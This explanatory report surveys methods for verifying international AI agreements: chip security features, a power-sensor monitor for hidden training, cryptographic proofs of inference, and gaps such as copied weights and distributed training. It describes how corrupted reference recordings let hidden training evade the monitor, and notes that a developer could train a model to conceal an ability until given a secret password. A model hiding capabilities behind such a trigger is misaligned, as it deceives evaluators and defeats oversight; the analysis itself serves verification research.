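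The other real conflict is over security features in existing chips. Harack and colleagues think states could quickly introduce checks based on these features, although they want more research on how well the features withstand attack. Scher and Thiergart doubt that any existing AI chip would withstand attack by a state that has physical possession of it.

The evidence favors the doubters, at least for agreements between rivals. On May 17, 2026, the research organization FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on the assurance and verification of AI development (AViD) for over 100 researchers and engineers. Their summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), says that existing features can show that a chip has loaded the expected model and that nobody has altered the code, but the verifier has to trust the manufacturer. The features also offer limited protection against sophisticated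 physical attacks. They are mostly unsuitable for the models an agreement would be most concerned with, the most powerful ones, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

The summary concludes that reports from the chips themselves are probably not enough on their own when a hostile state controls the data center. Existing hardware is therefore better suited to partners who share a data center, or to an early trial with a smaller model, than to a ban that one side wants to break.

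At the workshop, Baker outlined a possible way to avoid new hardware. The verifier would challenge a chip to prove what its memory holds or that the memory has been erased. If the chip has to fill its memory with the verifier's data, it has no room left for a hidden model.

### A sensor on one chip's power cable

Sensors outside the chip are another option, and recent measurements show how much they still depend on access. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested Scher and Thiergart's idea of comparing a chip's power use with recordings of approved workloads. Kimpson ran the test on a single Nvidia H200 (a successor to the H100) hosted by Amodo.

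A probe clamped to the chip's power supply sampled the current about 200,000 times a second, and the recordings came to 23.4 hours. The chip ran a small language model with 168 million weights. The permitted work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The check has four steps:

1. The verifier cuts a recording of permitted work into five-second windows and describes each with 25 numbers. These capture the pattern of the current and leave out its overall strength.
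2. Software learns what the permitted windows look like, without seeing any training.
3. The verifier scores a second recording of permitted work and sets a threshold that 95 percent of its windows stay below.
4. During monitoring, a new window starts every second. An alarm begins when three of five consecutive windows score above the threshold.

The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training, some only five seconds long, among permitted work. The monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

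Kimpson cites two earlier studies in which researchers taught software to tell training from inference by showing it examples of both. The studies reached 97 and 98 percent accuracy, but detection fell as low as 43 percent for one disguise that the software had never seen. Kimpson's check flags any work that doesn't resemble the declared work, so its designers don't need to anticipate disguises.

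This moves the weak point to the reference, the pair of recordings that define permitted work. Kimpson damaged the reference in several ways to test the effects.

| Flaw in the reference | Hidden training | Permitted work | Would the verifier notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 188 bursts detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours | No flaw to notice |
| Idle time missing from both recordings | Flagged, but the alarm was already on at the start of 164 bursts | In alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time | Yes, from the constant alarms |
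| Idle time missing from the first recording only | All 188 bursts missed | No alarms | Only by testing the monitor with known training |
| A little training mixed into the second recording | One kind missed completely | Fewer alarms than before | Perhaps not, even with that test |

In the third case, the software hadn't learned to recognize idle time, so it gave idle windows high scores. Those scores raised the threshold so far that training could go unflagged. When Kimpson tested the monitor on undisguised training, it flagged only 0.17 percent of the windows, whereas a working monitor flagged all of them. A verifier could run the same test.

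The last case is worse. Because 5 percent of the second recording may score above the threshold, training that fills about 5 percent of the recording is enough to raise the threshold into the range of the training scores. Open training still scored high enough for the monitor to flag over 99 percent of it, so the verifier's test would have succeeded while one kind of hidden training went unnoticed.

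Inspectors would therefore need to know everything the chip was running while they made the recordings, which is the intrusive access that the sensor was supposed to replace. They would probably also have to return when the company introduced a new kind of workload, since permitted work that was missing from both recordings set off alarms. The sensor only reduces how often inspectors need to see the code, though that may be enough to make access acceptable. A related open question in *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) is how to make secure systems for confidential testing fail detectably instead of silently.

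### From one chip to a data center

Kimpson's test conditions were far from those of a working data center. The largest models run on many chips at once, and the test model was about 2,400 times smaller than one with 400 billion weights. Kimpson also didn't test the detector against an operator who studies it and adjusts the disguise.

False alarms would become a problem too. One alarm in 8.8 hours, on each of 10,000 chips, comes to

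10,000 × 24 / 8.8 ≈ 27,000 alarms per day

One alarm is also too few to estimate a rate reliably. The true average for one chip could plausibly be anywhere from one alarm every two weeks to one every hour and a half.

A verifier looking for large training runs could ignore most of these alarms, because a large run would affect thousands of chips at the same time. If each false alarm lasts a minute, 27,000 a day would put about 19 of the 10,000 chips in alarm at any moment. A rule that inspectors investigate only when 500 chips are in alarm together would therefore rarely send them out needlessly. The rule would fail if false alarms had a common cause, such as a software update that changed the pattern on every chip overnight.

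Training may even be easier to detect from the power supply of a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) explains that chips in a large run work in step, so the regular fluctuations that training causes should grow in proportion to the number of chips, N. Fluctuations from the chips' separate power controllers are out of step and partly cancel out, so they should grow only with √N. With 10,000 chips, the training fluctuations would be 10,000 times as strong as with one chip, and the controller fluctuations only 100 times as strong.

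However, that study used synthetic data. Its model of training power is based on published measurements, but its authors had to devise their own model of inference power. As a next step, they propose using an outside meter to measure real training on many chips. So far, the evidence consists of real measurements of one chip and simulated measurements of a building.

### The case for starting with inference

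Lui sees growing interest in prioritizing inference-only verification and cites the verification plan of *AI 2040*, which proposes focusing first on inference and then on verified training.

There are good technical reasons for that order. Recomputation is easier for inference than for training. Violations are also easier to detect with sensors if all training is forbidden, because any sign of training is then a violation. If a data center may adjust existing models or train small ones, the permitted runs produce the same power fluctuations as forbidden ones. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, the verifier would then have to work out which run a signal belongs to and how large that run is. This would require measuring total energy, which only weakly limits a determined cheater.

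Companies also have their own reasons to pay for inference checks. The workshop summary singles out proof of which model version is running as both technically tractable and commercially useful. Auditors could use it to confirm that a company is serving the model they tested, and the company could use it to detect tampering by insiders. Commercial spending on these checks could fund tools that states might later adapt for a treaty. Training checks have no equally obvious customers.

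### Proving which model gave an answer

The most developed of these tools come from cryptography. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published on November 2, presents a prototype called FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers from several universities and companies. Anthropic mentions checks on compliance with pacing requirements as one possible use. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives details of how it works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with 400 billion weights:

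1. The provider spends about 39 minutes computing a commitment to the weights, which fits into 6.5 megabytes. It needs to do this only once for roughly 16 million requests.
2. For each answer, the provider computes a proof that the committed weights produced it. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes.
3. The verifier checks the proof on ordinary processors in about 20 seconds, without seeing the weights.

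The verifier can do this arithmetic on its own computer, whereas recomputation requires an audit room with chips that both sides trust.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that generating proofs with FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times the chip time of running the model normally. The lower figure is close to the average across tests, and the higher one comes from the heaviest load. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second, so 1,000 tokens take about 9 seconds. That is still much faster than the only earlier proof for the same model, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

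A data center that proved every answer would need 70 to 95 proving chips for each chip that serves customers. A random sample would cost far less. Suppose the verifier asks for proofs of 10,000 answers a day, the same number of checks as in the earlier example of recomputation. If each request has 1,024 tokens, the work takes

10,000 × 1,024 / 110 ≈ 93,000 seconds ≈ 26 hours

Two H100s could therefore keep up, whatever the size of the data center. The provider would first have to commit to a record of all its answers, for example through hashes from a network tap. Otherwise it could leave out suspicious answers once it learned which ones the verifier had picked.

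For sampled checks, then, cost is a smaller obstacle than the headline figure suggests, and model size may be a larger one. *Sable* (2026), which presents a rival system, notes that FlashProve used a version of Maverick with 4 bits per weight. At that precision, the weights take up about 200 gigabytes, compared with several terabytes for the most powerful models. The requests were also short compared with the long sessions of AI agents.

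Rivals also need secrecy. Sable's main proof reveals some information about the computation to the verifier, while FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal only that the claim is true. A verifier still has to trust the software. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to establish the protocol's main guarantees, partly because its AI model Claude had helped build the system and Claude's choices can be hard to audit. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Someone would have to check this by hand before a government relied on the system.

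Each proof covers one answer and doesn't show what the chips did the rest of the time. A company could produce perfect proofs for every answer it gives customers and still train a new model on the same chips at night. To support the claim that the chips do only inference, the verifier would have to combine the proofs with something that accounts for all the chips' activity, such as network taps or a sensor like Kimpson's.

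### Tests on full racks

Amodo is building a pilot that uses network taps and recomputation on a rack of H200s. Its recomputation method, DiFR, has to handle inference that doesn't always repeat exactly. For instance, adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change a chip's result, which can lead the model to pick a different token. At the AViD workshop, Roy Rinberg, who later helped develop FlashProve, presented a prototype that overcomes such problems. If it works on a full rack, operators may not need to rebuild all their software before a verifier can repeat their work.

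The startup Lucid Computing operates a testbed on racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the verification equipment, has authority over the test plan and publishes the results even when they are negative. This arrangement could provide an opponent who adapts to the detector, which Kimpson's experiment lacked.

Amodo's overview describes both projects without giving detection rates, costs or false alarms, so they aren't yet evidence that the methods work. A test on one rack can show whether a tap keeps up with the traffic and whether repeated answers match. But a large training run would spread over hundreds of racks, and a verifier would need to know that the taps covered every connection between them.

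### Working on training at the same time

Lui warns against putting all or most technical and political bets on inference-only verification, but she doesn't call it useless or want researchers to rush into training verification instead. Her warning is compatible with the plan in *AI 2040*, because she is concerned with how much depends on inference verification and the plan is concerned with the order of the work. They would conflict if people took "inference first" to mean that work on training verification can wait until the inference tools are finished.

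One reason not to wait is that inference-only verification mainly suits a complete pause on training. Training verification, which Lui considers arguably more demanding, would let some training continue. A government might accept a limit on large runs but reject a complete ban, perhaps because its hospitals want to adapt existing models or its safety researchers need to train small ones. If only the inference tools existed, nobody could check whether that government was keeping to the limit.

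To end a pause safely, states would also need the tools for verifying training. Lifland warns that a software overhang could lead to sudden bursts of progress once someone approves new training runs. An inference-only rule would reduce the danger somewhat, because it would also stop small training experiments on the monitored chips. But researchers and AI agents could keep developing ideas to try later, and the first runs after the pause might need checking most.

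Suppose the inference tools take two years to develop and the training tools five. If researchers work on them in turn, the training tools are ready in year seven. A pause that began in year two would then have to last five years, or else end before anyone could verify the limits that replaced it. If researchers work on both from the start, that pause would have to last only three years. But the field has so few people that working on both at once could slow progress on each.

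Work on training is at an earlier stage. The workshop summary describes it as a direction for future research, although two groups at the workshop discussed extending zero-knowledge proofs to show how much computation a training run used. The organizers' open questions include how to detect large training runs that a developer didn't report, and how to account for projects with several stages, such as those in which one model generates data to train another.

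Both approaches depend on finding the chips, and Lui's description of inference-only verification includes measures to account for undeclared computation. Inspectors could start registering chips and visiting data centers now, before either dispute is settled.

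## What no scheme can check

The test ban that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1963 left underground tests legal because they were the one kind that the two governments couldn't agree how to check. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, as Daley explains, and the inspections that might have settled doubtful cases were also opportunities for spying.

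AI verification schemes have gaps too, for three reasons:

- The designers leave a target out by choice, usually to keep inspections manageable.
- The target leaves too little trace for a verifier to find.
- States would not accept the check, because it would reveal too much.

Each reason calls for a different remedy. Designers can widen a scheme that is too narrow, and engineers may be able to build a better detector where current ones fall short. If states refuse a check, they need to be offered some way to protect their secrets, or a different bargain. Often more than one reason applies, as with underground tests.

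| Target | Main reason it escapes | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Small-scale use of compute | Left out by choice | Little trace; intrusive checks |
| Algorithms and know-how | Little trace | States and companies guard them closely |
| Copied weights | Little trace | Some schemes leave them out |
| Small amounts of training data | Little trace | Some schemes leave them out |
| AI in weapons and other mobile devices | States would not accept the check | Small models are often enough |
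| Computation spread over many sites | Little trace at each site | Thresholds exempt small sites |

None of these targets is completely out of reach. For each one, at least one published scheme covers part of the problem.

### Small-scale use

Most schemes deliberately exclude small computing jobs. Baker and colleagues see some benefit in this, because it limits governments' reach into ordinary computing. But a few people with a frontier model could do serious harm. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues point out that even a small amount of use might help someone create a biological or cyber weapon, so a verifier would have to examine a large proportion of all use closely. Even reading a conversation may not show whether the user intends harm, because a security researcher and a criminal could both ask a model to find the weaknesses in a program and get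 the same answer.

If negotiators lowered the threshold, they would run into measurement error. Many verification methods rely on samples and approximations, which may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. Suppose sensors can account for the work of a 20,000-chip data center to within 1 percent. The remaining 1 percent equals the work of 200 chips, enough to run 12 copies of a model that needs 16 chips.

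The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues comes closest to covering small clusters. It would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which Rahman describes as the most restrictive proposal in the literature. Inspectors would have to find and visit a great many small sites to enforce it, and clusters below the threshold would still be exempt.

Baker and colleagues think security features and network taps might let a verifier check smaller jobs on chips it already monitors, perhaps by showing every use of a particular model. The equipment would have to withstand tampering by a state, and it would provide no evidence about chips without it.

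### Algorithms and know-how

A better algorithm can fit in a short file or a researcher's memory, and it weakens other limits by reducing the compute needed for a given capability. A state can open one research team's records to inspectors, but Harack and colleagues note that it is much harder to show that no other team is doing the forbidden work.

Once the algorithm runs on a monitored chip, secrecy becomes the main obstacle. The code may be the most sensitive thing a developer has to declare. Testing whether it uses a certain technique reveals something about how the developer builds its models, and a series of tests could reveal a great deal. The developer can refuse a test that seems likely to expose too much. But the verifier may be unable to prove that a test is harmless without showing it in full, which would help a cheating developer prepare for it.

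This information is sensitive even when the parties are on good terms. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had a high level of access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." A rival government would presumably get less access. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even a verifier who saw all of it might not know how fast the research was going.

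Harack and colleagues come closest to a method for checking algorithms. Each developer would register a hash of its code, and a domestic regulator with permission to read the code would publicly vouch for it. A few years later, when the code was less valuable, the developer might have to publish it, and the hash would show whether it matched the code originally registered. Publication would also expose a regulator that had vouched for forbidden code. The verifier could also have small models trained on known data with the secret algorithm, to estimate how capable a large model should be. A large model that scored far below the estimate might have hidden capabilities.

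This verification would require developers to accept the eventual loss of their secrets, and it would cover only code that they declare or run on monitored chips. An untested idea exists only in people's heads and notes, so the verifier would have to monitor the people. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to account for everyone who could know a fact, but comparatively easy to account for all the most advanced AI hardware. AI systems might one day watch leading researchers continuously, but a state would still have to prove that nobody else could do the work, and the recordings would be a valuable target for spies.

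### Copied weights

Compute accounting tracks chip-hours. If someone copies a model to chips the verifier doesn't know about, the accounts for the known chips still balance, whatever the copy does. Copying also leaves the original file unchanged, so inspecting that file wouldn't reveal the copy.

Whoever holds the copy can also modify it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. This can take very little compute. Sixteen chips, each running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, perform about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP in 30 days, less than 0.02 percent of a training limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. Harack and colleagues think fine-tuning is nearly impossible to govern fully once weights have spread widely.

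Scher and Thiergart come closest to a solution by proposing to keep weights inside a few closely monitored data centers. The security would have to be in place before the developer finished the model, because a later inspection couldn't establish how many copies had already left. The proposal wouldn't work for models whose weights developers have already published. Monitored chips could block any model that isn't on an approved list, but Harack and colleagues suspect that this would be impractical because so many people use open models. It also wouldn't affect unmonitored chips.

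Another approach is to make stolen copies less useful. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. In 2024 they thought this was probably feasible for the systems of the time, given a few years of research, but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. Someone with the weights could try to train the refusal away, so the idea would work best with models that resist fine-tuning.

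Researchers have had some early success in making models that resist fine-tuning. However, Harack and colleagues point out that this resistance would also stop users from correcting safety problems they discovered later. Evaluators, who sometimes fine-tune a model to draw out abilities it doesn't show in ordinary tests, would lose that method too.

### Small amounts of training data

An agreement might ban developers from training on certain data, such as dangerous biological sequences. Suppose 1,000 of the 15 billion documents in a training set break this rule. An inspector who picked documents at random would have to read about 45 million for a 95 percent chance of finding a violation.

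Software could search all of a model's training data if the developer allowed it. But a developer could train a model on permitted data, then train it further on a small amount of forbidden data, using too few chips to be noticed. This is why Baker and colleagues don't promise to verify compliance with rules that apply to all of a model's training data.

*Verification for International AI Governance* contains the components of a stricter check. The verifier would examine the declared data, confirm that exactly those data and the declared code produced the model, and later compare the finished model's hash with that of the model in use. Even brief extra training changes the weights, so the hashes would no longer match. This check comes closest to enforcing a rule on all the training data, but it would need a practical way to verify large training runs, which researchers have yet to develop.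 It also works only if the verifier can check the model in use. The check would miss an altered copy on unmonitored chips, so part of this gap is the problem of copied weights.

Even a complete check of the data might not achieve the rule's purpose. Widely known science might be enough for a model to produce dangerous insights. A developer can also have one model write training material for another. Harack and colleagues expect this to be very hard to detect, because the algorithms and the amount of compute could look normal. To trace such material, a verifier might have to track everything every large model writes, which they consider probably infeasible.

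### Weapons and other mobile devices

Inspectors can visit a civilian data center without learning how a country fights, but an adversary could use nearly any detail of an autonomous drone's design to develop countermeasures. This is the main reason Harack and colleagues expect severe political barriers to detailed rules on AI in weapons. They consider four things a state might try to prove.

| Claim about the weapon | Main obstacles |
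|---|---|
| The AI can't control certain functions, such as firing | Inspectors would have to study the hardware, and a remote system could still give the command |
| The onboard computer is too weak for full autonomy | Inspectors would learn about the weapon's design and limits |
| The weapon carries an approved model | The owner could change the software after the inspection |
| The military used the weapon within the rules | The evidence would reveal operations, personnel and equipment |

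Some of these obstacles are only partial. A weapon that needs a remote system's permission to fire has to stay in contact with that system, which is difficult when the enemy is jamming signals. The rule would therefore still limit the weapon's range and autonomy.

A state would need special hardware to prove which model a weapon carries. The hardware would have to let inspectors identify the model, perhaps even from wreckage, without letting them read it. Harack and colleagues estimate that, on optimistic assumptions, developing this hardware might take several years of focused work. Another design would tie one model permanently to one device, but it would prevent software updates, which militaries may need often. Chips could also shut down or lose some of their abilities when they detect a violation, but few armed forces would want a weapon that might do this in combat.

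The fourth claim comes closest to being checkable with existing technology. The military would log how it used the weapon and immediately give the other side hashes of the logs. It would reveal the logs themselves much later, possibly years after a conflict, and the hashes would show whether anyone had altered them.

Human experts or software would then have to judge whether the logged actions were legal. Human experts would learn military secrets by doing this. Software could do it privately, but nobody knows how to turn requirements such as those of international humanitarian law into an automatic test. A rival might also object to waiting years for the answer. In current diplomatic discussions, states mostly apply their own interpretations of the rules, and other countries see very little of how they do so.

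Limits on large-scale computing don't fill this gap. Baker and colleagues say their scheme might verify rules on frontier models specialized for military purposes, but they note that small-scale AI may often be enough for a narrow military task.

### Computation spread over many sites

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish distributed training, which uses several clusters instead of one, from decentralized training, which relies on contributions from a community. Policy debates often confuse the two. Both can make a training run harder to detect and to shut down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, drawing on their work, reports that startups had trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents, but that it was unclear whether these methods could keep up with the frontier.

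In 2026, Rahman estimated what a well-funded developer could do in up to two years with many sites that each had no more computing power than 16 H100s. Sites that small would not have to be registered under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The simulated sites exchange results only occasionally, over ordinary consumer internet connections thousands of times slower than the links in a data center.

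| Training compute | Sites needed | Cost of hardware | Compute for an equally good model in one data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The first column accounts for the inefficiency of slow connections. The last column also accounts for the limited memory at each site, which forces the developer to train a smaller model on more data than is ideal. At the highest level, the resulting model is only about as good as one trained in a single data center with a fifth of the compute.

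How practical distributed training is therefore depends on the threshold. A run at 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 32 H100s, which a verifier could easily overlook. A run at 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 75,000. Satellites might miss each site, but a good chip registry would show that a very large number of chips were missing. These results come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments. Its assumptions about larger runs are mostly pessimistic for the developer, so a real developer might do better.

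*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also presents the much more skeptical view of Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best. If distributed training continues to scale, frontier runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. Rahman's figures suggest that the largest runs are not yet undetectable, because they still need so many specialized chips. Kryś and colleagues likewise think export controls remain relevant.

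Scher and Thiergart's proposal to track chips comes closest to covering this gap, since it doesn't depend on spotting buildings. It would need a nearly complete registry, and they acknowledge that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centers. Rahman would make more clusters register by adding a memory threshold to the one for computing power, and also recommends whistleblowing and forensic accounting. Even if inspectors find a site, they might be unable to prove that it took part in a larger run.

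### A verified limit and the danger behind it

A rule can also fail when verification works perfectly. Suppose a rule bans the deployment of any model that scores above 20 percent on a test of skills useful for making biological weapons. A company's model scores 18 percent, the verifier confirms that the result is genuine, and the company deploys the model. The company has complied, but the model may still be dangerous.

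Baker and colleagues say their scheme doesn't address how to specify rules well, which they describe as an important unsolved problem. They note that determining whether a limit on compute or a test score addresses the actual concern would require a separate analysis.

A test can show that a model has an ability but can't show that it lacks one. Users often keep discovering new abilities for months after a model's release. A dishonest developer might also train a model to hide an ability until it receives a secret password. Harack and colleagues are unsure whether even experts with full access would find the hidden ability without a lot of time and resources.

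Tests also go out of date. METR estimates how long a person would need to do the tasks that AI models can complete. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that time had been doubling every four months. At this rate, if negotiators revised their tests once a year, models could complete tasks eight times as long as at the previous revision.

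When nearly every new model does well on a test, the scores no longer help evaluators tell which models are more dangerous. They then need a harder test, and at first nobody knows what score on it should cause concern.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. METR had added longer tasks and some that require judgment, which software can't simply mark right or wrong. One task was to design new evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, so verifiers couldn't yet rely on AI to replace their outdated tests.

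Scher and Thiergart would prefer a safety case to a compute threshold. A safety case comes closest to closing this gap because it concerns the danger itself, but it would need better evaluations, and they think the science of evaluations is at an early stage.

Baker and colleagues suggest that rule-makers may need conservative thresholds, reassessed periodically. Harack and colleagues mention capping model size somewhat below that of the smallest model that could plausibly pose a significant threat. Both ideas require rule-makers to estimate where the danger begins and decide how much margin to leave. Experts can improve the estimate, but the margin is partly a political choice. The same was true in 1963. Daley points out that the rival inspection proposals reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept.
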